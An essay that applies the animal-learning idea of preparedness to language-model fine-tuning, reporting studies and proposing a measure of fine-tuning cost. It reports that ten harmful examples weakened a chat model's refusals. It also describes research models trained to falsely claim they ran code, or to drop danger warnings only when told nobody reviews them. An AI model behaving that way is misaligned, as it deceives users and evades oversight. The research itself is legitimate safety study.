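# Why a few fine-tuning examples elicit some behaviours in language models and not others

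## How language models are trained, and what counts as a small signal

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small dataset. Companies and researchers use it to give a model a house style, a specialism or a different manner. The amount of fine-tuning needed varies far more between changes than their apparent difficulty suggests. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found that ten harmful examples were enough to weaken the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

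Other behaviours are much harder to elicit, even within a single model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on three bad habits: claiming to have run code it had not run, lashing out at the user, and recommending hard drugs. When they let only a random 5% of the trainable weights change, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims about running code and 0% for the other two, although none of the three looks harder to write than the others.

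Psychologists have found the same unevenness in animals. They call it preparedness, meaning how little training a learner needs to acquire a particular association or behaviour because of its earlier history. For language models, this raises the questions of why a small training signal is enough for some behaviours and not others, and whether anyone can know before training which behaviours it will be enough for.

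### Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a vast corpus. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the first stage of pretraining covered about 3.9 trillion tokens.

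A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on demonstrations of good responses. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Post-training also includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with access to the finished model can then fine-tune it again on their own data, using the same methods.

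Supervised training reduces the model's cross-entropy loss. For one token, the loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a reply in the training data opens with "Sure" and the model gives that token a probability of 1/64, the loss on the token is 6 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. The loss on a whole reply is the sum over its tokens, so a 20-token reply with a probability of 1/2 at every token has a loss of 20 bits, which means the model would produce exactly that reply about once in a million attempts.

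*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss on a token, in bits, is the length of the message needed to send that token to someone who has a copy of the same model. Text the model already expects takes few bits to send. The paper uses this idea to define excess description length, a measure of how much generalisable information a model absorbs from a training set.

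Training lowers the loss in gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Practitioners also measure the loss on a validation set, which is data held back from training, to check whether the model is learning anything beyond the training examples.

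Training loss and validation loss can diverge quickly. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions and saw the training loss drop from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second. These sharp drops came exactly when the questions began to repeat, which suggests that the model had memorised many of them after seeing them once. In a follow-up run, the validation loss got worse over the same period because the model had become overconfident without getting better at the task. A model can therefore memorise an example from one exposure without learning a behaviour that carries over to new inputs.

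### Adapters and directions

Changing every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many researchers train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. They freeze each original weight matrix *W* and add the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor, and training changes only *B* and *A*. The width of the thin matrices is the adapter's rank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for which a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

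A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations change with the text. Activations are the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer computes for each token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of behaviour, such as refusal. Asif and Amiri worked with a small set of directions that represent refusal in the original model. As they fine-tuned on their ten examples, the activations on harmful requests moved steadily away from those directions.

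In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze the weights of 18 language models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the activations of every token in every input. Average accuracy across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smaller models, the vectors had 43,008 parameters in total, while the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million.

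A constant vector cannot tell one question from another, so whatever separates the right answer to this question from the right answer to the next has to come from the frozen weights. I take that to be

 good evidence that the training mostly brought out something the models already had. It is not airtight, because constant vectors also learned an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table about as well as LoRA did, and no pretraining could have supplied those. Gröger and colleagues therefore count a capacity as already present only if the gain holds on inputs that were absent from the training data.

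They also repeated the test on 15 successive versions of OLMo-2-7B, and whether the vectors worked depended on what the model had already learned in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens.

### The units of a small signal

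A small signal is a fine-tuning intervention that is small in a stated unit. The unit must be stated because there are at least six possible units.

| Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Distinct examples | Different items in the training set |
| Epochs | Passes through those items |
| Steps | Updates to the weights |
| Trained parameters | Numbers that training may change |
| Size of the weight change | Distance between the weights before and after |
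| Bits | Information, measured through the loss or the reward |

The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Training on ten examples for 100 epochs with a batch size of 1 takes 1,000 steps, so a very small dataset can still involve a fairly long training run.

For a fixed number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples can even work better than training once on a larger set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on worked reasoning for 51,200 steps, using either 51,200 examples once each or 400 examples 128 times each. Training on the 400 examples gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Part of the difference arose because models that don't finish their reasoning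 give no answer. Models trained for one epoch finished in 24% of attempts, compared with 89% for models trained for 32 epochs.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a standard test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single mathematics problem. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. But the single-problem run was long, and each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem. With one such problem, the average test score rose by 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000, long after the model had mastered the problem itself. Another problem that worked well was about wind pressure on a sail, and before training, the model could already nearly solve it. One problem about a sail can hardly contain the algebra and geometry of the whole test, so most of the gain must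 have drawn on what the model had before. Wang and colleagues trace part of the gain to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

Training can change very few parameters and still use plenty of data. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which set the mixture of fixed patterns derived from the model's own weights. They used 7,500 problems, three epochs and four attempts per problem. The starting score is a little uncertain, because the paper also quotes another group's result of 88.2% on the same test for the model before this training, so here too some of the gain may be formatting. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

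Morris and colleagues explain the gap in terms of bits of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and that bit concerns only what matters for the task. A written demonstration carries many more, because the model has to fit every token, including incidental phrasing, and 13 numbers can't store that much. Even within one experiment, the number of bits depends on what is being measured. The rewards in their run could have carried up to 90,000 bits, whereas 13 numbers of 16 bits each can store 208.

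Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that a small change to a model's weights can still change its behaviour widely. Their theorem sets a minimum for how much a model's outputs change on inputs outside the fine-tuning set. That minimum grows with the size of the change on the fine-tuned examples, and with how much the weight changes that alter outputs on those examples also alter outputs elsewhere. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and few examples, and the experiments use linear and simple non-linear models. The paper therefore gives reason to think such wide effects can occur in language models, but does not measure them there.

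The size of the signal matters as well as the unit used to measure it. The model learned none of the target behaviours when Kane and colleagues trained too small a fraction of its weights, and the differences between behaviours disappeared when they trained all of them. The contrast between invented code runs and angry outbursts appeared only at fractions in between.

### Capability, tendency and context

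If nobody has seen a model do something, the model may lack the capability, have it but almost never use it, or use it readily in some context that nobody has tried. Fine-tuning can act on any of these, but the amount needed is likely to differ between these cases.

Language models can often do things they have no tendency to do, and ability alone is evidently not enough to make a behaviour quick to induce. Google's Gemma3-27b-it, for example, is multilingual but does not habitually answer English questions in modern Greek. Kane and colleagues had to train at least 25% of the adapter's weights to instil that habit fully. For expressions of emotional distress, which Gemma already produces in some long conversations, training 5% of the weights came close to the effect of training them all.

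Donoway and colleagues call it elicitation when training brings out a capability that the model already has in latent form, and teaching when training supplies structure that the model lacked. Li and Liu (2026) make a similar distinction in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, using "creation" instead of "teaching", and ask what "already has" can mean. A language model gives almost every string of tokens a probability above zero, so counting everything it could possibly produce would rule out almost nothing. They propose asking what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. A behaviour that occurs on average once in 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 responses but only a 2% chance in a test of 20, so researchers using the smaller test would usually miss it.

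Li and Liu also show how such a rare behaviour can take over abruptly. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal end point satisfies

log [*q*(a) / *q*(b)] = log [*p*(a) / *p*(b)] + [*R*(a) − *R*(b)] / β

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after training, *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Let a be the one-in-1,000 behaviour and b everything else. If the last term is 3, a rises to about 2% of responses. At 7 it passes half, and at 10 it reaches 96%. A steady increase in the training signal thus looks like nothing for a while and then like a sudden change of character, although the model has only reweighted what it could do from the start. Theirs is a position paper, and the formula describes an ideal optimum, which real training runs only approach.

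Context is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Kane and colleagues built versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, indicates that nobody will review the responses. One of them omits warnings about obvious dangers under that condition but gives them otherwise. For comparison, they trained versions that behave well under both conditions. Ten prompting attacks elicited the bad behaviour from both kinds at indistinguishable rates. But they also fine-tuned both kinds on examples of the behaviour without that system prompt, allowing 5% of the weights to change. In each of the five pairs, the version with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster.

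Laziness, which meant completing only some of the items in a list, was the exception among the five habits. Even the version that already had this habit learned it slowly at 5%. Kane and colleagues suspect the list format is the reason, since the other four habits all appear in ordinary prose.

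## Preparedness in animal learning

The idea of preparedness comes from research on conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue because of what has followed it before. The best-known example is Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food. For decades most researchers assumed that an animal could connect any cue with any consequence about equally well, as long as it could perceive both. Gregory Kimble, a learning researcher quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook, said in 1956 that experimenters could condition almost any activity to any stimulus the animal could perceive.

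The assumption that all associations are equally learnable was convenient because it let researchers look for the laws of learning in any experiment, such as one with a rat pressing a lever, and expect the results to hold for other species, cues and rewards.

### Garcia's rats

John Garcia came across strong evidence against this assumption while studying radiation. He and his colleagues gave rats low doses and found hardly any effects, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts that the researchers suspected a difference in taste, because the chamber had plastic water bottles and the home cages had glass ones. When they sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats' drinking fell sharply.

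Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, crossed two kinds of cue with two kinds of punishment. Thirsty rats licked a spout, and each lick brought both a sweet taste and a burst of light and noise. Some rats then received a foot shock, while others became ill from X-rays or a toxin. After several pairings, the experimenters tested the rats' response to the taste alone and to the light and noise without the taste.

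| Cue at test | Rats that had received shocks | Rats that had become ill |
|---|---|---|
| Light and noise | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Sweet taste | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

An obvious explanation for any one of these cells is that some cues are easier to notice than others. The full table rules that out. If *L* is the strength of learning for a given cue and punishment, and "light" stands for the light and noise together, the result was

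*L*(taste, illness) > *L*(light, illness), but *L*(taste, shock) < *L*(light, shock)

Avoidance depended on the combination of cue and punishment. If taste were simply the more noticeable cue, the rats would have avoided it more in both comparisons. A difference in harshness between illness and shock would not explain the result either, because a harsher punishment should have increased avoidance of both cues. Domjan points out that the result is as much about shock as about illness, although people usually remember it as a discovery about food poisoning. The rats that received shocks had tasted the saccharin every time but learned little about it.

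Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981) that some reviewers wanted fewer treatments and others wanted more. Garcia's group repeated the design with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues, and got the same pattern. The rats avoided pellets of a particular size after shocks and pellets of a particular taste after illness.

Garcia also challenged the belief that a consequence has to follow its cue almost immediately for an animal to connect the two. Rats drank sweet water and later received an injection that made them sick, and delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened their aversion to the water. The same held for a pleasant consequence. Rats short of the vitamin thiamine came to drink more saccharin-flavoured water if they received thiamine after drinking it, even with a half-hour delay. Other experiments have found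 taste aversions when illness came four to six hours after the taste, and Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over such delays in other situations.

The results for smell were different. Garcia reports that rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed at once, but not if it came 30 minutes later. If a distinctive taste had accompanied the odour, they later avoided the odour alone, even when the illness had been delayed by two hours. How easily a rat learns about a cue can therefore depend on which other cues are present.

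### The continuum of preparedness

The American psychologist Martin Seligman experienced this kind of learning himself. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) describes eating filet mignon with sauce béarnaise one evening in 1966 and starting to vomit about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him for at least the next 13 years, but he developed no dislike of the steak or the white plates. He soon learned that a stomach flu was going round, which gave him good reason to think the sauce hadn't made him ill, but it still tasted foul to him.

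In a 1970 paper, *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning*, Seligman proposed that associations lie on a continuum from prepared through unprepared to contraprepared. He defined an animal's preparedness for an association by how little input (trials, pairings or bits of information) it needs before it reliably shows the response that counts as evidence of learning.

A rat's aversion to a taste that preceded illness is at the prepared end, because one pairing of the taste with illness can be enough to produce it. Pressing a lever for food is a reasonable example of the unprepared middle. Rats have no special tendency to treat levers as a source of food, but they learn to press them with repeated rewards. Some of the best examples of the contraprepared end come from two animal trainers.

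Keller and Marian Breland had studied with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for training animals with rewards, and they ran a business that supplied performing animals to fairs, shops and television. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Most of the training went well, but some failures kept recurring.

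The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held on to it for several seconds. When the Brelands asked for two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display. Raccoons handle crayfish in a similar way, which may help remove the shell.

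Pigs took longer to fail. They learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and at first did it quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, the pigs began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

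The Brelands called this instinctive drift, in which a trained act gives way to the species' natural ways of getting food. The raccoon fits the contraprepared end of Seligman's continuum fairly well, since extra training never produced the two-coin act in a usable form. The pigs fit less well, because they quickly learned to perform well and then got worse with further practice. A count of trials up to the first reliable success would have made their behaviour look easy to train. Seligman's measure doesn't include how long a behaviour lasts once it is established.

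### Four claims that need separate evidence

Seligman soon applied the idea to phobias. Many people intensely fear snakes, spiders or heights, but few fear electrical outlets, which are a more common danger in a modern home. He suggested that natural selection had left primates ready to learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors.

This theory contains at least four claims. Prepared associations form quickly. They are selective, so an animal links a cue more readily to one consequence than to another. They resist extinction, the fading of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the consequence. And they have an evolutionary origin. A response could easily meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a person may learn a lasting fear of cars from one bad crash, but cars are too recent for that fear to have an evolutionary origin.

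Seligman also suggested that prepared learning follows its own laws and depends less on conscious reasoning. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, report that animal-learning researchers criticised the idea of separate laws early on and have not taken it seriously since the 1970s. Selectivity has held up much better, with support from studies of many species and of several kinds of learning besides fear.

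### Fear conditioning in people

Arne Ohman and his colleagues began to test the theory on human volunteers in the 1970s. In a 1975 experiment, they showed people pictures for eight seconds each and gave them an uncomfortable but not painful electric shock as each picture disappeared. Some volunteers saw pictures of snakes or other things that people often fear, while others saw neutral pictures, such as houses. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and compared these volunteers with others who received the pictures and shocks separately or only the pictures.

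People who received one shock paired with a fear-relevant picture kept responding to the picture more strongly than the comparison groups did, over ten further showings without a shock. Five shocks paired with a neutral picture did not produce such a lasting response. The experiment comes close to Seligman's definition because it compared the amount of input needed for the same result.

Later experiments gave more mixed results. Ohman's group switched to a design in which each person saw two pictures of the same type, such as a snake and a spider, with shocks after only one of them, and measured learning as the difference between the responses to the two. Volunteers learned very quickly with both fear-relevant and neutral pictures, and the advantage for snakes and spiders appeared only during extinction. Ohman and Mineka suggest that both groups learned too fast for a difference to show.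 That may be right, but these studies still provide little evidence of fast acquisition, though they provide good evidence of slow extinction.

The group also looked for a crossover like the one in Garcia's rats. In a 1978 experiment, the pictures signalled either a shock or the start of a reaction-time task. The learned difference lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms when the pictures signalled shock, and the reverse was true when they signalled the task. Vincent LoLordo and Anastasia Droungas objected that the task had produced almost no visible learning during training. Ohman and Mineka reply that eight training trials were perhaps too few, and that the difference during extinction must have come from something people learned in training.

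Some evidence also suggests that people learn a different kind of response to snakes and spiders than to neutral things. In experiments by Edwin Cook and colleagues, volunteers' hearts sped up at pictures of snakes and spiders that had signalled a shock, as happens in people who already fear the animal. Neutral pictures that had signalled a shock made the heart slow down, which is a typical sign of attention. Skin conductance can't distinguish the two responses because it rises with both interest and fear.

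### Monkeys that had never seen a snake

Adult volunteers have heard about snakes all their lives. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided such prior exposure by using laboratory-raised monkeys that had never encountered the objects in the experiment. The experiment relied on monkeys' ability to acquire a fear by watching another monkey behave fearfully.

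They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy snake. Then they edited the tapes, replacing the snakes with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The fearful behaviour was identical in both versions, which mattered because earlier work had shown that observers acquire more fear when the animal they watch is more frightened.

Twenty-two monkeys each watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session had two tapes with six one-minute scenes of fear on each, so every monkey saw 144 of these scenes. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters measured how long the monkeys took to reach over the actual toy snakes or flowers for a treat, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

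The monkeys that had watched the snake tapes became slower to reach over the toy snakes and more distressed by them, while those that had watched the flower tapes still reached quickly over the flowers. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, one group saw another monkey react fearfully to a toy crocodile and calmly to a toy rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile. The second group feared neither toy, and its distress at the rabbit went down.

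In a separate experiment by Cook and Mineka, monkeys learned to use the filmed flowers as a cue for food about as fast as they learned to use the toy snakes. So the flowers were not too dull or too hard to see on the screen.

The monkey results support the claims about acquisition and selectivity better than the human results do. They provide no evidence about extinction, because the monkeys never learned to fear flowers and so had no such fear to lose. How widely the monkeys showed the fear they did learn is also somewhat uncertain, since some results from a second testing apparatus fell just short of statistical significance. But the tests took place days after the last tape, so the effect was more than a passing reaction.

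### Sensitisation and earlier experience

Garcia and Koelling did not include a group that received the punishments without the cues, so sensitisation could have explained their result. In sensitisation, an event makes an animal more reactive to certain things without teaching it any connection. A sick rat might become wary of all strong tastes, and a shocked rat of all sudden lights. If so, the crossover would not require any association between cue and consequence.

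Van Miller and Domjan tested for this effect and found it. Shocked rats reacted more to lights and noises but not to tastes, and ill rats reacted more to tastes but not to lights and noises. The effect was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after the injection that caused illness.

They then designed an experiment whose results sensitisation could not explain. Each rat had a single training trial, in which licking a spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by shock or illness. The next day it received the other punishment, with no cue. Every trained rat had therefore experienced both shock and illness before the test, and the groups differed only in which of the two had followed the cue. Rats almost completely stopped drinking if the light had preceded shock or the taste had preceded illness, but the other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

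Garcia responded to this criticism by writing that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning", a term for apparent learning that does not depend on pairing. He also argued that if illness makes a rat selectively sensitive to tastes, that is itself a sign of the bias he was describing. This is a fair point, but a short-lived change in reactivity differs from a learned association, and the one-trial experiment was needed to show that rats had also learned the association.

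Another possible explanation is that the rats had learned before the experiment which kinds of events go together. An adult rat has eaten thousands of meals, each with a taste followed by a feeling in the gut, but has rarely had a taste followed by pain in its feet.

To test this, Domjan and colleagues used rats with almost no experience. Five-day-old pups can't see or hear, so the experimenters used the feel of smooth cardboard in place of light and noise. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. The pattern was similar in one-day-old pups. Someone could still appeal to experience in the womb, though it is hard to see how that would link texture with shock.

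Unlike adults, the one-day-old pups learned to avoid a taste only if illness followed at once, and they did not learn if it came 30 minutes later. Selectivity and learning over long delays are therefore separate abilities, although adult rats show both in taste aversion.

Researchers had published about 3,000 reports on taste aversion by the time Domjan reviewed the field, but he counted fewer than a dozen papers that tested two cues with each of two consequences, five of them from his own laboratory. The evidence is good, but it comes from far fewer researchers than its prominence in textbooks suggests.

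### Expectations and slow extinction

Earlier experience is a harder problem for the human studies. In 1995 the British psychologist Graham Davey argued that researchers could be attributing too much to evolution. On his account, people come to the laboratory already expecting something bad to follow a picture of a snake. One or two shocks confirm the expectation, and it then takes many pictures without a shock to undo it. The expectation could come from culture, or from a judgement about how dangerous the animal is and how well it matches the particular punishment.

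People do have such biases. When experimenters pair pictures and shocks at random, volunteers tend to overestimate how often the shocks followed the fear-relevant pictures. Ohman and Mineka count this as support for selective associations, but it fits Davey's account just as well.

Experiments with modern dangers can help separate the two accounts, because people also expect these to be harmful. Kenneth Hugdahl and a colleague found that conditioned responses to snakes and spiders extinguished more slowly than responses to electrical outlets. Edwin Cook's group found slower extinction for snakes than for guns, even though the unpleasant stimulus was a loud noise, which fits a gun better than a snake. In that experiment, however, the results for snakes did not differ significantly from those for household objects.

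A third study, by Hugdahl and Bjørn Helge Johnsen, had a contrary result. Pictures of guns pointing straight at the viewer, paired with a loud noise, produced conditioning as strong as pictures of snakes paired with shock. Davey took this as evidence that a modern threat can produce conditioning as strong as an ancient one. Ohman and Mineka attributed the result to sensitisation, since people responded strongly to the pointed guns before any noise, and continued to do so even when the gun pointing sideways signalled the noise. They also concede that a strong shared cultural history could make an object work like a prepared one.

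The dispute seems very hard to settle with this kind of experiment in adult humans. The laboratory-reared monkeys are a better test because they had no experience of snakes and no culture of stories about them. If they still expected snakes to be dangerous, they would have to have been born with that expectation, and most of Seligman's claim would then be right.

Slow extinction is now the weakest of the four claims. The first failures to replicate it appeared in the 1980s. Ohman and Mineka dismiss most of them, in one case because the volunteers had hardly learned to fear any of the pictures, so there was little fear to extinguish. They also list successful replications from several laboratories. But in 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues systematically reviewed the skin-conductance experiments with pictures of snakes and spiders, and concluded that most of the comparisons did not show the predicted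 resistance to extinction. The review does not affect the rat and monkey results, which concern what animals learn in the first place. But it does mean we shouldn't infer that something learned quickly or selectively will also be hard to undo.

### The circularity objection

Seligman defined preparedness as ease of learning, and his theory then uses preparedness to explain that ease. This invites the objection that the explanation is circular. Saying that rats learn to avoid a taste after one bout of illness because they are prepared to explains nothing if the only evidence that they are prepared is that they learn in one trial.

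The definition is harmless as a measurement. We can call a substance brittle because it breaks easily, then look for the cause in its structure. The problem arises when researchers try to explain the cause, because it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for almost any result. If the monkeys had learned to fear flowers, someone could have explained it by saying that some flowers are poisonous.

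To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence about an animal's history that does not come from how it learns. For such evidence, some asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how dangerous the object of each patient's phobia would have been to people before modern technology. In samples of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, most phobias scored 4 or 5. But the judges presumably knew which phobias are common, and that knowledge could have influenced their ratings.

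Cook and Mineka had the same difficulty with their crocodile. They chose it partly because monkeys that had grown up in the wild were afraid of it, and they acknowledge that there is very little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys. They suggest testing primates from places without dangerous snakes. If predation produced the bias, these primates should lack it. Seligman had hoped for a programme of such comparisons between species and habitats. By 1980 other papers had cited his article more than 300 times, but he called it a failure because this research had not followed.

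### Breeding prepared learning in fruit flies

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens found a way to control the history directly. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that they were made in hindsight.

Their 2014 paper, *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning*, starts from the prediction that, over many generations, a population should become better at learning from the kinds of cue that have been reliable and worse at learning from others. A fly that remembers which colour marked the worse of two places to lay eggs will leave more offspring if that colour continues to mark the worse place. If the colour matches the worse place only by chance, remembering it doesn't help the fly and may lead it to choose the worse place.

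Dunlap and Stephens tested this by pairing quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, with colours and odours. They varied the reliability of each pairing between populations and maintained these differences for 40 generations. They set the conditions in which the flies chose where to lay their eggs and let selection act on the flies, rather than picking out good learners to breed.

The researchers then tested how well the flies learned. In populations where odour had been reliable and colour had not, the flies had become more sensitive to the pairing of quinine with odour and less sensitive to its pairing with colour. Other populations also changed in line with how reliable the cues had been in their past. The review *Origins of Knowledge* describes the result as support for the hypothesis that the reliability of associations over a species' history shapes what that species learns easily.

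This answers the circularity charge because the history and the learning are measured separately. The experimenters knew from their own records how reliable each cue had been, so before testing any flies they could predict which association a population should learn more easily. The prediction could have failed, for instance if the flies had become better at learning about both cues or about neither.

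The experiment shows that a history of reliable cues is enough to produce prepared learning, and that someone who knows the history can predict which associations will be easy to learn. It can't show that predation by snakes produced the bias in monkeys, because there is no comparable record of their ancestors' history. The same fly populations can't be tested further, because Dunlap's laboratory lost them when it had to shut down during the pandemic, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing.

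## What "prepared" means for a language model, and how to measure it

The fruit-fly experiment worked because the researchers knew each population's history before they tested what it could learn. People who study language models have some of the same advantages. They can search the pretraining data of open models such as OLMo, and they can make any number of identical copies of a model and train each on something different. They still need a definition of preparedness for models and a unit for comparing behaviours.

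### A definition for a model and a behaviour

Seligman measured preparedness by how much input an animal needs before it reliably shows a response. For a language model, the equivalent is the smallest signal, in a stated unit and under a fixed training procedure, that brings a behaviour to a stated rate on new prompts. In symbols,

cost(*M*, *b*) = the smallest *s* for which the rate of *b* in *A*(*M*, *s*) is at least *r*

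where *M* is the model before training, *b* the behaviour, *s* the signal, *A* the training procedure and *r* the target rate. The lower the cost, the more prepared the model is for the behaviour.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how prepared a chat model is to end its replies with a question. The researcher trains one copy on 1 example, another on 2, then 4, 8 and so on, always with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Each copy then answers 500 prompts that appeared in none of the training sets. If the target is for 50% of replies to end with a question, and the copy trained on 8 examples is the first to reach it, the model needs between 5 and 8 examples. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones are used, so the researcher should repeat the series with different draws.

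The test uses new prompts to rule out memorisation. The starting rate also matters, because a model that already ends 45% of its replies with a question needs little training to do so more often. The source of the examples counts as part of the procedure, since bad demonstrations can make a behaviour seem harder to elicit than it is.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define something very close to this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. They measure a task's complexity for a given model as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on the task with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or an adapter, so all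 three can be compared in bits.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length. Similarly, the number of examples used to elicit a behaviour is only an upper bound on the number needed, because better-chosen examples might work with fewer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled cutoff between a small program and a large one, so they plot the score against program length. The terms prepared, unprepared and contraprepared also lack sharp boundaries when we apply them to models.

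The fact that a behaviour takes little fine-tuning to elicit doesn't by itself show that earlier training prepared the model for it. Almost any network, pretrained or not, would quickly learn an easy behaviour such as answering every question with "yes". In principle, comparing the task's difficulty with and without the model would separate these cases. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the length of the shortest program for the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program with it. But they have no good way to estimate the first length, so nobody has measured the difference.

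Comparing several models on several behaviours is more practical, for the same reason that Garcia and Koelling crossed two cues with two punishments. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained adapters for seven models on the same three datasets. They then compressed each adapter to the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement, and divided the file's size by the number of values in the original adapter. Labelling items in financial reports took the fewest bits per value on six of the models, but mathematics took fewer on Qwen2.5-7B. The ranking of the datasets therefore depended on the model, so the measure describes a model and a dataset together.

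In one of their comparisons, mathematics surprisingly took more bits per value on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, than on its close relative Qwen2.5-7B (1.03 against 0.41). This is probably because the measure covers only what each model gained from the fine-tuning. The specialist presumably had the easy gains already, and the remaining ones may take more bits to store. Anyone who uses a measure like this should check that the models are learning the same thing from the same starting point.

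Like Seligman's definition, this one only describes ease of learning, and explaining it takes separate evidence about what the model's training contained.

### Where the analogy with animals holds and where it fails

The analogy holds in its main claim that a learner's history shapes what it later learns easily. In models, researchers can test this by changing the earlier training and measuring the effect on later learning. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a component skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it then needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the same kind of evidence that the fruit flies provided over 40 generations, but it is much faster to collect.

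The comparison is weaker in other respects, partly because pretraining is itself learning. In animals, a bias may come from evolution or from the individual's own experience. A language model starts from random weights, so nearly everything it brings to fine-tuning comes from earlier training of the same weights, with much the same loss. It is therefore useful to ask which stage of training, or which part of the data, prepared the model.

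Natural selection also favours biases that help an animal leave offspring, whereas pretraining favours whatever helps a model predict text. Pretraining on many quarrels will make a model better at predicting them, and so may prepare it to quarrel, whether or not quarrelling is useful.

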